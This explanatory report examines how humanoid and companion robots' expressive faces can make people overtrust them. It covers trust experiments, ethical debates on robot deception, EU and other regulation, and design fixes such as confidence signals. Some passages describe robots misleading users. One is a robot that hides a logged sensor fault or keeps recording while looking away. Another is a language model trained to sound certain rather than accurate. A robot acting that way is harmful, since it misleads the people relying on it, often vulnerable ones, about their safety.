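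A companion robot may not need to be good at chores. If someone buys a robot to talk to, an expressive face is part of what they are paying for, and the robot may do that job well. Problems start when its owner also lets it give out medicine or teach a child.

Humanoids sold for housework have less elaborate faces, but their makers still think carefully about the impression they give. NEO wears a soft knitted suit, and its designer worried that broad shoulders would make people feel threatened, according to eWeek's *1X's $20K Robot Targets US Homes in 2026*. Live Science's *Would you trust a humanoid robot with your household chores?* (2026) reports that the San Francisco startup Tau Robotics hires out robots to clean homes for $30 an hour, and that they wear company uniforms and have names like Chelsea and Elon. Like the sign on the Georgia Tech evacuation robot or the delivery logo at Harvard,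 the uniform could suggest that someone competent has given the machine this job.

### How reliable are they?

It's much easier to find out how these robots look than how often they fail. In its launch announcement, 1X calls NEO the "most capable humanoid on earth". The company says NEO can lift over 150 pounds and is quieter than a refrigerator, but gives no success rate for any chore or figure for falls. According to OODA Loop, 1X hadn't said which functions would work without human help at launch.

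*Teleop, not autonomy, is the path for 1X's NEO humanoid* (Crowe, November 2025) described a "major gap" between what NEO could do and the independence 1X was promising for 2026. Crowe had never seen a humanoid do a household chore from start to finish. Newer machines may have narrowed the gap. By August 2026, UniX AI had announced commercial deliveries of Panther, a wheeled humanoid that can fry an egg and make a bed. But a robot that can fry an egg might still fail often, and a demonstration wouldn't reveal that.

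*Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) tested how well general-purpose language models could control a simulated Unitree G1 humanoid in ten tasks. The models practised each task five times, kept their notes and code, and then made ten scored attempts at each in new rooms. The best, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts, and Claude Fable 5.2 came second with 43.

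GPT-6.2 Astra's average success rate of 61% is a poor guide to how well it does any particular chore. It succeeded every time at playing a toy piano, adding on an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart, which accounts for 30 of its successes. In the other seven tasks it succeeded in 31 of 70 attempts, or 44%. Across all the models, only five dishes were put in the dishwasher rack in 90 attempts, and no model got any laundry into the washing machine. Someone who watched the robot play a tune flawlessly would be right to be impressed, but that wouldn't be a reason to trust it with dishes.

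A manner that stays the same across tasks can't reflect differences this large. In principle, the models in this test could have conveyed their abilities better than a robot with separate systems for speech and movement, because the model controlling the body could also do the talking. A model that had dropped the dish in all five practice attempts could have warned people before the sixth. But the test measured only how well the models did the tasks, so it doesn't show whether they could predict their own failures. It also took place in simulation, where failures do no damage, and products like NEO control their bodies differently.

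There isn't much evidence from real workplaces yet. According to Nexithon Technologies' *The Humanoid Deployment Ledger* (2026), the robot maker Agility has committed to nine facilities, but only one customer has confirmed a deployment. The same article cites an estimate by Alex Zhou, founder of the robotics company LinkerBot, that about 20,000 humanoids were installed worldwide in 2025. Zhou said that the number working was in the low thousands and that people had bought most of the others for entertainment. In *CEO of viral backflipping robot company says robots are still years from* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), the founder of Unitree predicts that humanoids won't have their "ChatGPT moment" for years.

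### Who is moving the arms?

A robot's record is harder to interpret when a remote operator helps it. Suppose a robot carries pans safely 95% of the time with an operator and 70% of the time alone. Its owner watches ten successful deliveries without realising that an operator controlled them all. The owner's confidence would be justified as long as the operator was there, but the robot's face might look the same when it worked alone.

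NEO's owners should be less easily fooled, because they book the expert themselves, but their guests might not know about the expert. Most people's first impression of these robots also comes from videos, which often don't make clear whether the robot is autonomous. Token Runner's *Who's Holding the Controller?* (2026) checked ten widely watched videos from robot makers in October 2026. Three, all from the company Figure, stated that the robot was autonomous, and a fourth labelled some of its footage. Five didn't say either way, and the site couldn't check the last one. This is a small count by a small site, and an unlabelled video may well show an autonomous robot, but viewers can't tell whether it does.

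A humanoid robot's manner can lead people to overestimate what it can do, much as participants in Wizard of Oz studies credit a robot with the intelligence of the hidden person controlling it. The participants' illusion lasts only for the session, but a buyer might remain under a similar one and rely on the robot at home.

### When one robot advises and another acts

If a humanoid's speech and movement come from different systems, people ought to judge them separately. In *Investigating Cross-Agent Trust Transfer*, Hei, Gioumatzidou and colleagues (2026) tested whether people do this, using two robots. NAO, a small humanoid, gave people suggestions during three drawing tasks, and a robotic arm called Franka carried out the actions. The researchers varied whether NAO's advice was accurate and whether the arm was reliable.

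When NAO gave accurate advice, people trusted the arm more as well, but inaccurate advice didn't change their trust in it. People might have reasoned that a team that built one good robot had probably built another, but good advice about a drawing is weak evidence that a different machine can hold a pen steady. The arm's reliability didn't significantly affect how closely people followed NAO's suggestions, which is reasonable, since advice can be good even if the arm carrying it out is clumsy. When both robots did badly, people relied on them less and took longer to decide.

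If the same thing happens with humanoids, a robot that suggests a good recipe may gain some unearned trust in its ability to carry the pan. The effect could be stronger when the adviser and the arm share a body and a name, because people would have less reason to see them as separate. Hei and colleagues didn't test this, and they varied the accuracy of NAO's advice rather than how confident or caring it seemed. Their experiment shows that trust in advice can carry over to trust in physical actions, but not that a friendly manner is enough to cause this.

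In *Bridging the Awareness Gap*, Zhao, Duggi and Yuan (2026) separated the talking robot from the working one in a different way. Thirty people asked for a snack or a drink, and a wheeled robot with an arm went to another room to fetch it. In one version, the humanoid Pepper waited with them and gave spoken and visual updates on the other robot's progress, including its failures. In the other, people heard nothing about its progress unless the task failed completely.

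With Pepper's updates, people's ratings of the system's dependability rose from 3.36 to 4.18 out of 5. The system's actual success rate rose only from 86.7% to 90%, or one extra delivery in 30. So people can see a robot as much more dependable when it has become only slightly more reliable.

That doesn't mean they trusted it too much. Pepper's updates were true, and people could decide whether the other robot should try again after a failure. The dependability questions also covered whether people felt in control, and they had good reason to. And a rating of 3.36 may have been too low for a system that worked 87% of the time. Zhao and colleagues didn't test a version in which Pepper gave reassurances unrelated to what the other robot was doing. If that raised ratings just as much, the effect would clearly be a problem.

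### Help that doesn't come

A robot's appearance can suggest a service that doesn't exist. In 2019, NBC News reported that a woman in Huntington Park, California, had sought help from a security robot when a fight broke out in a park. The robot was marked "Police" and had an emergency button. When she pressed it, the robot told her to step out of the way and continued its patrol. Someone else had to phone 911. The button wasn't yet connected to the police department, and calls went to the robot's manufacturer, Knightscope, instead.

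She overestimated what the robot could do, although almost anyone would have made the same mistake. The word on its side and the button misled her. The robot had no human face and showed no concern for her. A humanoid with a kind voice and a police uniform might have been even more convincing, but we can't tell that from this incident. It is also a single case that made the news, and nobody reports on the times people ignore a security robot and call the police themselves.

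People can read personality into a robot's strange behaviour. When a humanoid started rolling around on the floor at the World Robot Conference in Beijing in August 2026, RIA Novosti's *В Пекине гуманоидный робот начал валяться на полу, как "капризный ребенок"* (2026) compared it to a "capricious child". If the cause was a fault, the comparison is misleading, because a tantrum ends by itself but a fault may recur and could hurt someone nearby.

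### Applying laboratory findings to these robots

The reasons people gave for trusting robots in experiments probably apply to newer humanoids. Like the Georgia Tech volunteers, visitors to a house cleaned by a robot in uniform may assume that nobody would have given the robot a job it couldn't do. Owners may also stop checking on a robot after a few good weeks, as people did with the cat feeder. Neither effect depended on a feature that newer robots lack.

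The percentages are much less likely to carry over to a robot like NEO. Everyone in the main Georgia Tech study followed the robot, but that doesn't mean nearly everyone would let NEO carry hot oil past a toddler. Many of the experiments were also so small that their percentages are uncertain even for the situations they tested.

A robot's manner could influence people more than it did in the laboratory if the robot is better at conversation. In Heron and Lau's study, the encouraging robot's advantage shrank when the analysis included sessions in which its speech recognition had failed. Newer robots should have fewer such failures, so people may respond more strongly to their encouragement. But many people have now caught chatbots making things up, and they may be more sceptical of a fluent robot than participants in older experiments were. Only new experiments can show which effect is larger.

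Most of the experiments were also very short. Even the men in Topoglu's study spent less time with Pepper than an owner might spend with a home robot in its first weekend. Zhao and colleagues note that their short laboratory study of healthy adults can't show how people would rely on a robot over months at home, or how they would rely on one they needed for care. Research on humanoid safety hasn't filled this gap. Sárosi (2025), in *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life*, reviewed 121 studies from 2021 to 2025 and found that most were about physical safety and fewer covered social and ethical questions such as trust.

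Laboratory results may apply best to people who don't own the robot. An owner can learn over a few months that it is good with laundry and bad with pans. A babysitter or visiting grandparent is meeting it for the first time, as participants in experiments do, and may have only its face and voice to judge by when it offers to handle a pan.

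## Is a caring robot face deceptive, and what do the rules say?

Suppose an older woman lives alone with a home robot. When she tells it she feels unsteady, it leans towards her, looks concerned and says, "I'm worried about you." Its fall detector is meant to phone her daughter when she falls, but it misses four falls in ten. She thinks it misses one in twenty, so she stops wearing her alarm pendant.

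She has overtrusted the robot. Suppose she will fall once this year, lying undiscovered is a loss of 100 units, and the nuisance of wearing the pendant, which always works, is a loss of 10. She expects to lose 5 units by leaving the pendant in a drawer, but her real expected loss is 40.

Someone who calls the robot's face deceptive might mean that the robot doesn't really care about her, or that its look of care makes the detector seem better than it is. Only the second complaint concerns overtrust. If the company installed a nearly perfect detector, she could safely give up the pendant, even though the robot would care no more than before.

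That complaint also depends on whether people take a worried look as evidence that a robot works well. No experiment described so far has isolated this effect. The ethical debate has mostly been about whether robots care.

### Can a robot deceive if nobody meant it to?

The company probably didn't set out to mislead her. Sorell and Draper, who are sceptical about talk of deceptive robots, hold that deception requires an intention to create a false belief. They call a robot deceptive only when its design makes people take it for a real human or animal. The woman knows that her robot is a robot, so by this standard it doesn't deceive her.

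Sharkey and Sharkey (2020), in *We need to talk about deception in social robotics!*, focus instead on the person who ends up with the false belief, whether or not anyone intended it. Birds avoid the viceroy butterfly because it looks like the inedible monarch, though the viceroy doesn't intend to deceive them. Some people with dementia who are given baby dolls in care homes come to believe the doll is a real baby and give up their bed for it, though its makers only meant to produce a toy.

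A robot's face may mislead people because of how it was selected, whereas a doll does so by accident. The viceroy butterfly's markings spread because they fooled birds. Similarly, if a company tests ten faces and keeps the one customers trust most, it may end up with a face that makes the detector seem better than it is, even if nobody at the company wanted that.

An obvious objection is that this makes deception far too common, since almost any product can give someone a false belief. Sharkey and Sharkey reply that deception is wrong only when it does harm, whatever anyone intended. They distinguish the harm of believing that a robot cares from the harm of overestimating what it understands. For example, a robot minding a child might not know whether the child has picked up scissors for a craft project or to poke them into a toaster.

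The two kinds of harm can add up. Sharkey and Sharkey worry that relatives will visit less if they think a robot is meeting an older person's need for company. If the daughter visits less, her mother may lie undiscovered for longer when the detector fails.

### Three kinds of false signal

The philosopher Danaher argues in *Robot Betrayal* that critics of deceptive robots conflate different kinds of deception. In his account, a robot deceives when it sends a signal that violates what people normally expect of such signals, and this serves some further purpose of the robot or someone else. He distinguishes three kinds of deception by what the signal is about. The table gives examples using the fall detector.

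| Kind of deception | What the signal does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| External state | Misrepresents something outside the robot | It tells her it has reached her daughter, but the call failed |
| Superficial state | Suggests an ability or inner state the robot lacks | It looks watchful but can't detect many falls |
| Hidden state | Conceals an ability or inner state the robot has | It looks attentive although its software has logged a sensor fault |

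Danaher thinks that a signal of the superficial kind usually isn't deceptive at all. We can't look inside other people's minds, so we judge whether they love us by how they behave. He argues that we should judge robots in the same way. If a robot consistently acts as though it cares, we are entitled to treat its care as genuine, at least for ethical purposes. (This is a claim about evidence. He doesn't argue that caring is nothing more than behaviour.)

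Many people reject this. The sociologist Sherry Turkle holds that "simulated feeling is never feeling", so a robot that shows concern tricks people into thinking the relationship is mutual. Coggins (2025) argues that robots can't be friends because they fail a requirement of friendship that involves honest communication. The woman's safety doesn't depend on which side is right about whether the robot cares.

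Danaher's view is less favourable to the robot when it comes to the detector. He accepts that painting eyes on a robot doesn't show that it can see, and that we need to check the rest of its behaviour, for instance by asking it to describe what we are wearing. A signal becomes deceptive if it is inconsistent with other things the robot does, as when a robot looks worried about falls but rolls past its owner lying on the floor.

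Unfortunately, its owner may discover the inconsistency only when she falls and the detector misses it. She could test the detector by pretending to fall, but few people would do that often enough to estimate its failure rate. If she doesn't test it or fall, she learns nothing about it, and if she falls twice in a year, there is a 36% chance that the detector will catch both falls (0.6² = 0.36) and seem perfect.

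Danaher considers hidden state deception the most serious kind, and illustrates it with an example from *Averting Robot Eyes* (Kaminski, Rueben and colleagues, 2017), an essay on privacy and home robots. A robot turns its eyes away from someone, as a tactful person would, while a concealed camera keeps recording. Danaher calls such deception a betrayal when the robot has become something like a friend. Companies that sell robots as companions invite the trust people give to friends, so he argues that they should accept the duty of loyalty that comes with it.

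Hiding a known fault seems worse than not knowing about it. But if concealment is the main offence, a company can avoid committing it by never measuring how often its detector fails, and the woman is in the same danger either way. Sharkey and Sharkey's test handles this better because it depends on the harm a company should have foreseen.

### Dishonest anthropomorphism

Kaminski and colleagues also proposed the principle of honest anthropomorphism, which a robot breaks when its humanlike features give a false impression of what it is doing. *Robot Eyes Wide Shut* (Leong and Selinger, 2019) builds on this principle by classifying the ways robots can break it. According to Danaher's summary, Leong and Selinger point to psychological research in which humanlike features automatically trigger expectations about how someone will behave. A malicious designer can exploit those expectations.

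This explains how a face could mislead someone who knows that the robot has no feelings. A nurse who looks at a patient with concern has noticed the patient and would notice a fall. A robot's eyes may follow its owner around the room without being connected to its fall detector, but they still suggest that it is watching over her, even if she never thinks about whether it cares.

Danaher objects that Leong and Selinger don't clearly separate pretending to have an ability from concealing one. The distinction matters for deciding how much to blame the company. But pretence is the more urgent problem for someone deciding whether to keep her pendant, because she needs to know what the robot can't do.

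### Do people just play along?

Some philosophers think that people who call such robots deceptive underestimate the user. Coeckelbergh (2017), in *How to describe and evaluate "deception" phenomena*, compares the illusions of technology to stage magic, which the magician and the audience create together. People at a magic show know they are watching a trick and enjoy it anyway. The woman may likewise know that her robot's worry is an act and still enjoy coming home to it.

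This is a good answer to the complaint that the robot doesn't care, but it doesn't help with the detector, because people who play along with a performance haven't agreed to be wrong about safety. A theatre audience knows that the fire on stage is fake but still assumes that the emergency exits open. Sharkey and Sharkey add that very young people and people with cognitive difficulties are less likely to know that the robot is performing, and companies design care robots partly for these groups.

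Damiano and Dumouchel defend emotional robots on different grounds. They argue that emotional expressions help people coordinate with each other or with robots, and that whether an expression is true or false depends on how well it does this, not on what is going on inside the person or robot. The worried look does badly by that standard because it leads the woman to rely on the robot for help that often doesn't come. Their theory doesn't require robots to have feelings, but it still gives us a reason to object to the look.

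Another defence blames people's own habit of seeing minds everywhere, even in the vacuum cleaners they name. *Disambiguating Anthropomorphism and Anthropomimesis in Human-Robot Interaction* (Axelsson and Shevlin, 2026) distinguishes this habit from what designers do. It uses "anthropomorphism" for users perceiving human qualities in a robot, and "anthropomimesis" for developers designing humanlike features into one. Someone who thinks a plain vacuum cleaner looks sad has imagined the sadness themselves, but when a robot with moving eyebrows looks worried, its designers intended people to see that.

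Aroyo and colleagues argue that designers know about this habit and so have to allow for it, and that designers may deceive people through negligence as well as on purpose. Sharkey and Sharkey agree that developers and sellers share the blame for a harmful deception they should have foreseen. They also doubt that people have much choice about how they react to a robot that seems to need or notice them. It would be harsh to blame an 85-year-old for thinking that a robot with a worried face is worried.

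### Admitting to being a machine

*Towards A Framework for Levels of Anthropomorphic Deception in Robots and AI* (Babel, Saunderson and Rismani, 2026) ranks designs by how far they present the robot as human. Level 0 robots aren't presented as human at all. Level 1 robots have humanlike features but openly remind people that they are machines. A level 2 robot acts as if it had aims of its own and doesn't correct people who believe it does. A level 3 robot claims to have emotions, beliefs or a lasting self.

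The woman's robot claims to feel an emotion when it says "I'm worried about you," which puts it at level 3. Babel and colleagues would allow level 3 only in rare cases where it is absolutely necessary, such as talking someone out of suicide. They think level 1 should be standard for most uses, with phrases like "I am just a robot."

They name overtrust as one of the risks of humanlike design, but their levels measure claims to be human, not claims to be competent. A level 0 box on the wall labelled "Fall protection" could have the same bad detector and be just as dangerous. If the robot told the woman "I am just a robot", that would correct any belief that it cares, but she would know no more about the detector. She might even trust the detector more if, like some people, she thinks machines don't make mistakes.

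### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, has rules on both manipulation and disclosure. Its bans on certain practices have applied since 2 February 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service last updated in October 2026. Article 5 bans AI systems that use purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, but only if the technique impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made, and causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. A related ban covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability, or social or economic situation.

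These bans could cover a company that knew its detector was poor and designed a worried face to persuade older customers to give up their pendants. They are much less likely to cover a company that chose the face because buyers liked it. The technique has to be purposefully deceptive, even though distorting people's behaviour can be just an effect of it, so the law is closer to Sorell and Draper than to Sharkey and Sharkey. The ban on exploiting vulnerability doesn't use the word "purposefully", but it still requires showing that the robot exploited the woman's age.

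The duty of disclosure protects her even less. Under Article 50, companies must make sure people know they are interacting with an AI system, unless this is obvious. The law firm Cobalt (2026) notes that the article has applied since 2 August 2026, although the EU postponed other parts of the Act. The woman already knows that her robot is a machine, and Article 50 doesn't require the robot to tell her how often it fails.

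The Act's rules for high-risk AI address overtrust more directly. They require makers to state a system's accuracy in its instructions and to design it so that the people overseeing it can stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much. But these rules won't apply directly to most robots. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a set of amendments dated 8 July 2026, moved machinery out of the part of the Act where the rules apply in full. Machinery would normally include a motorised home robot. The European Commission must instead write matching requirements into the EU's Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028.

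Even then, the rules may cover a robot's fall detector but not its face. They will apply only to high-risk AI that is itself machinery or serves as a safety component. The amendments describe a safety component as one whose intended purpose, as its provider defines it, is to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property. They exclude systems meant only for user assistance or convenience. A fall detector fits if the company sells it as protection, but perhaps not if it's called a convenience feature. Software that only makes the robot look concerned almost certainly doesn't fit.

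Ståhl and Romani (2026), in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers*, criticise the change for leaving safeguards unsettled for two years. They imagine a forklift whose automatic brake fails to recognise a colleague stepping out from behind boxes, and leaves no record of why. A fall detector can fail in a similar way. However, the delay also affects AI in other regulated products, where the high-risk rules don't apply until August 2028. Ståhl and Romani also worry about an even narrower definition of "safety component", which seems more serious because it could remove protection permanently.

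### The Machinery Regulation

The Machinery Regulation will replace an older directive on 20 January 2027. Its design requirements cover machines that operate with some autonomy and whose behaviour can evolve. Where relevant, such a machine must respond to people appropriately, for example through words, gestures or facial expressions, and must communicate its planned actions in a way they can understand.

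This rule is about whether people can understand and work with the machine. A robot that looks concerned and announces "I'm going to the kitchen" might satisfy it completely. The rule doesn't expressly require a robot's expression to match its chance of success, though a lawyer could argue that a reassuring face isn't an appropriate response from a robot whose detector has just failed.

### Standards and guidance

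Technical standards give makers more detailed instructions. The 2014 edition of ISO 13482, the international safety standard for personal care robots, deals mainly with physical dangers, such as collisions and robots that tip over. It also covers harm from a robot's wrong autonomous decisions, which is relevant to the detector, but it doesn't set a test for whether a robot's expression exaggerates its reliability. Humanoids can also fall on people if they lose power. Work on a new ISO standard for robots that must actively keep their balance began with industrial machines. Sárosi found that updates to key safety standards were lagging behind the technology.

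British Standard 8611, a guide to the ethical design of robots, comes much closer. Its 2016 edition lists deception, intentional or not, as an ethical hazard and advises designers to avoid deceiving people through a robot's behaviour or appearance. That could cover a worried face that makes a detector seem better than it is. But the standard is only guidance, and its advice on deception emphasises making clear that a robot is a robot. An earlier set of British principles for robotics, which Sharkey and Sharkey discuss, similarly tells designers to make clear that a robot is a machine and not to exploit vulnerable users through deception.

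### Chinese and American rules

In December 2025, China's internet regulator published draft rules specifically for AI that imitates human personality and interacts with people emotionally. The draft required providers to remind users that they were dealing with AI, and prohibited using emotional traps or false information to lead them into unreasonable decisions. The final rules may differ. Under the draft, a companion robot that frightened its owner into buying an upgrade would clearly be prohibited. A sincere-looking robot with a bad fall detector would be a harder case, because its sincere look would have to count as false information or an emotional trap.

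In the United States, Hartzog (2015) recommended that the Federal Trade Commission, the national consumer protection agency, oversee consumer robots with a "light but steady" response. The agency can act against business claims or omissions that are likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something important to them, and it doesn't have to prove that the company meant to deceive. An advertisement in which a worried-looking robot rushes to help someone who has fallen could be deceptive if the robot often fails to notice falls. This approach fits the woman's problem better than a duty to disclose that the robot is a machine, although it would be harder to apply to a robot's expression in her living room than to an advertisement.

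### Who is liable?

Aroyo and colleagues list liability among the open questions about overtrust, because it determines how makers, owners and others share the risk. The EU's new Product Liability Directive will cover products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026, and it explicitly includes software. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but not that the maker was careless.

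A product is defective under the directive if it doesn't provide the safety that people are entitled to expect. Courts have to consider its design and how the maker presents it, among other things. The woman's lawyer could therefore argue that a robot that looks worried about falls leads its owner to expect it to notice one. This may be the most direct way for EU law to take account of a face that makes a robot seem more reliable than it is, although only after someone has been hurt.

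She could still lose. The company might point to the detector's real failure rate in the manual, and the court would have to decide whether that disclosure outweighs the effect of a face she sees every day. She would also need to show that the missed fall made her injuries worse. Showing that she had stopped wearing the pendant because of the robot would help her case, but people often can't say afterwards why they trusted something.

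Sharkey and Sharkey propose that companies should have to prove, before anyone is injured, that robots for sensitive uses, such as the care of children or vulnerable older people, are beneficial and don't cause psychological harm, much as drug companies must provide evidence for a medicine. That would require a lot of testing for a product that changes with every software update. For this woman's robot, the tests would also have to measure how many falls it misses and how many its owners think it misses.

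## How can a robot's expression be made to match its reliability?

Even a much better fall detector will sometimes miss a fall, so makers also need to keep a robot from seeming more capable than it is. They could tone down its humanlike features, make it look unsure when it is likely to fail, warn people who rely on it too much, or teach people its limits.

### Toning down humanlike features

Ullrich and colleagues pass on a common suggestion to avoid features that encourage people to treat a robot as human. A humanlike robot can seem familiar, so people may expect it to respond as a person would. Removing those features is also simple, because the maker doesn't have to work out when the robot is likely to fail.

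Making a robot's face less expressive might not achieve much, though. In Holbrook's drone experiment, people gave in to a plain machine with a text box almost as often as to an expressive humanoid, and people trusted the Georgia Tech evacuation robot even though it had no face. A maker who removed a robot's eyebrows but kept its uniform and fluent speech might keep the more persuasive features.

Making a robot less expressive also has drawbacks. *Toward an Interaction-Centered Approach to Robot Trustworthiness* (2025) cites evidence that people understand a robot better when it explains itself with its body than when it uses only words, and that they often find humanoids easier to understand. If a robot looks at a doorway before driving through it, people know to step aside. A companion robot would also lose much of its appeal.

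Makers could keep only the expressions that give people information. A robot could still use its gaze to show where it is about to go, but it wouldn't look concerned about falls it can't detect. None of the experiments described so far tested this combination.

### Estimating the chance of failure

A more ambitious remedy is to make the robot's expression depend on its chance of success. The robot estimates how likely it is to fail, compares the estimate with a threshold, shows doubt if the estimate is above it, and leaves the person to decide what to do. The display can mislead people if any of these steps goes wrong.

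The right threshold for showing doubt depends on how bad a failure would be. In the earlier example of the hot pan, a spill was a loss of 100 units and carrying the pan oneself was a loss of 20, so the robot should show doubt when the chance of a spill is above 20%. If the pan holds cold water and a spill is a loss of only 25, the threshold rises to 80%. A robot that can't tell oil from water will use the wrong threshold even if it estimates the chance of a spill perfectly.

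Much of the recent work on robots run by large AI models is about how to estimate a robot's chance of success. Zollo and Zemel tried two ways to partially correct the mismatch between a model's confidence and its success. One combines the model's confidence across several wordings of the same instruction, and the other rescales its confidence separately for each part of a movement. *VLAConf* (2026) proposes scoring how well successful demonstrations support what the robot is doing, then using records of success and failure to turn that score into a probability.

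Godwin retrained the robot-control model OpenVLA to make its confidence higher in successful attempts than in failed ones. When a successful attempt was compared with a failed one, the retrained model's confidence was higher in the successful one 73% of the time, up from about 45%. The average number of successes fell from 58 to 55 in 100 attempts. That drop could be chance, but few makers would accept a real drop in exchange for a more accurate face. The simple add-on that Godwin also tested doesn't change the robot's movements, and the retrained model wasn't clearly better than the add-on at ranking attempts.

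A signal that ranks attempts correctly 73% of the time may be less useful than it sounds. Under standard statistical assumptions, it could warn of two-thirds of failures while also giving false alarms before a third of successes. Suppose a robot carrying a pan of hot oil would spill it 30% of the time, and its owner carries the pan instead whenever the robot looks unsure. The table shows the average loss per pan.

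| What the owner does | Average loss |
|---|---|
| Always lets the robot carry the pan | 30 |
| Always carries the pan | 20 |
| Carries it when the robot looks unsure, and the signal is this good | 18.7 |
| Carries it when the robot looks unsure, and the robot does so at random | 25.7 |

In the third row, the robot looks unsure before 43% of attempts. The owner loses an average of 8.7 units by carrying the pan at those times and 10 through spills without warning, which is only slightly better than ignoring the robot and always carrying the pan. In the last row, the robot looks unsure just as often, but its expression is unrelated to the chance of a spill. The owner would do better to ignore it, because they hand over the pan when the robot looks calm, and it still drops the pan 30% of the time.

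These figures also apply only if the warning comes before the robot picks up the pan. Godwin measured confidence 130 and 260 steps into each attempt, when a real robot might already be halfway to the table.

Warnings during a task can still help if the robot can stop safely. *INSIGHT* (2025) describes a method that uses several signs of uncertainty in a robot's control model to predict when the robot should ask a person for help. Changes in those signs during an attempt predicted the need for help far better than a single overall score did. A robot might therefore start a task calmly and ask for help as its uncertainty grows.

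Naderi and colleagues suggest that after repeated errors, the robot should ask a person to confirm its actions or switch to a mode in which it verifies its work. This is easier to build than a rule that depends on the model's confidence, but it does nothing about the first few errors.

### Showing doubt

People can see doubt in a robot that has no face. Bector, Yeoh and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Uncertainty*, showed 55 people animations of a robot arm reaching towards an object. When the arm moved directly and paused only once, 47 people called it confident. When it paused five times and backed away three times, 34 called it hesitant and 14 called it fearful. In a separate comparison, 54 of the 55 thought an arm that backed away five times looked more hesitant than one that backed away once. Movement could therefore show how uncertain a robot is.

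The people in that study knew they were supposed to judge the robot's state, and they didn't have to decide whether to rely on it. Someone who is busy chopping onions might not notice the pauses, or might just think the robot is slow. *Dance2Hesitate* (2026) cites a similar result from an earlier experiment by Hough and Schlangen, in which observers judged a robot's uncertainty more reliably when its designers had made it express uncertainty through its actions. That experiment also concerned what people noticed in the robot's behaviour.

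Movement can also show that a robot cannot do a task. In *Expressing Robot Incapability*, Kwon, Huang and Dragan (2018) designed movements for tasks such as lifting a cup that is too heavy. The robot keeps its hand on the cup and raises its elbow, which shows people what it is trying to do and why it is stuck. In an online study of 120 people, 95% of those who saw movements like this identified the robot's goal, compared with 60% of those who saw a robot repeat the failed action. People also rated the more expressive robot as more trustworthy, although neither robot could do the task.

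The method works only if the robot has already detected that it can't go on. It also doesn't cover failures of grip or perception, so it wouldn't help a robot that had misjudged where the pan's handle was.

Robots that acknowledge their failures can gain trust too. In *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* (Tabatabaei, Kostakos and Johal, 2026), 54 people solved puzzles with a robot arm that failed three times. After a failure, the robot either carried on as if nothing had happened, explained the error, or just apologised and said that something might have gone wrong. People rated it higher on trust and intelligence when it acknowledged a failure, even with the vague apology, which left them to find and fix the problem.

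People may be right to prefer a robot that tells them when to step in. But the researchers scripted the failures, so the robot could acknowledge them without detecting them. A robot that has to detect its own errors will miss some, and people who have heard it report several may take its silence to mean that everything is fine.

If a language model produces the robot's speech, its training may also make it sound sure. According to *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025), people who rate language models' answers often prefer confident ones whether or not they are correct, and models trained on these ratings tend to favour certainty over accuracy. A maker with a good estimate of the robot's chance of failure could therefore still sell a robot that sounds certain it will succeed.

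### How people respond to doubt

González-Oliveras, Engwall and Majlesi (2025), in *Sense and Sensibility*, tested whether a robot's expressions of doubt change what people do. Forty Swedish high-school students discussed eight true-or-false statements about electric circuits with Furhat, a robot head with a projected face. The students gave an answer, heard the robot's answer and arguments, and then answered again.

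On four of the questions, the robot seemed certain, neutral or uncertain. To seem uncertain, it spoke more slowly, paused, tilted its head, half-closed its eyes and said things like "I might be wrong". Students who had disagreed with the robot switched to its answer 94.4% of the time when it seemed certain, 82.6% when it was neutral and 71.4% when it seemed uncertain. Seeming uncertain appears to have had some effect, but students still switched most of the time.

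These percentages come from only 55 disagreements and match counts of 17 out of 18, 19 out of 23 and 10 out of 14. The difference between the certain and uncertain robots was significant in the researchers' statistical model, but a simpler test of the same counts is less convincing, since a difference at least this large would appear by chance about 14% of the time.

The robot was right on all four of those questions, so its doubt could only lead students away from correct answers. On two easier questions, it argued neutrally for the wrong answer, and students deferred to it in 34 of 45 disagreements (76%). Showing doubt would have been much more useful on those two questions.

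A robot could also state its chance of success as a number. In *How Users Understand Robot Foundation Model Performance through Task Success Rates*, Sheidlower, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave 112 people online various kinds of information about robot arms doing kitchen tasks, including the arms' real success rates, which the researchers presented as the robots' own estimates. People were more confident in a robot when its estimate was higher. They were also better at predicting whether a robot would succeed when they had its estimate, and got 61.9% of those predictions right.

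That is a modest result. The robots succeeded in about 66% of attempts on average, so someone who always predicted success would have done slightly better. The researchers may have underestimated people's accuracy, however, because they counted everyone who wasn't confident of success as predicting failure.

A bigger concern is that even an accurate estimate can lead to overtrust if people treat a likely success as nearly certain. When people were most confident that a robot would succeed, its estimate averaged only about 76%. A robot that fails about a quarter of the time shouldn't carry the hot oil, since the limit in that example was a 20% chance of failure.

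When a robot asks someone to take over, the outcome depends on that person's skill. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026), novices were about as confident as experts in their decisions to intervene, but they did worse, and in some scenarios worse than the robot did by itself. An owner who has never operated a robot arm might spill the oil that the robot would have delivered safely.

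### Warning people who rely on a robot too much

Another option is to watch what people do and warn them only when they seem to be making a mistake. *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration* (Okamura and Yamada, 2020) treats someone as overtrusting a machine if they leave it a task they would do better themselves. Its system warns anyone who does this at least twice in three consecutive tasks.

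They tested the system online with a simulated drone that inspected roads for potholes. For each stretch of road, participants chose whether to rely on the drone's inspection or check the image themselves. In good weather, the drone was right 90% of the time. During a later thunderstorm, it was right only 50% of the time, while people who checked the images themselves were right 86% of the time. The table shows how often people checked the images themselves once warnings could appear.

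| Type of warning | Images people checked themselves |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Red warning sign | 37% |
| Cartoon drone with expressive eyes | 37% |
| Falling tone | 42% |
| Written message | 63% |

A permanent display of a robot's reliability can be accurate and still have little effect. Throughout the experiment, a gauge on the screen showed everyone how reliable the drone was, but people who got no warnings kept relying on it. The share of images they checked themselves rose only from 15% to 22%, which could be chance.

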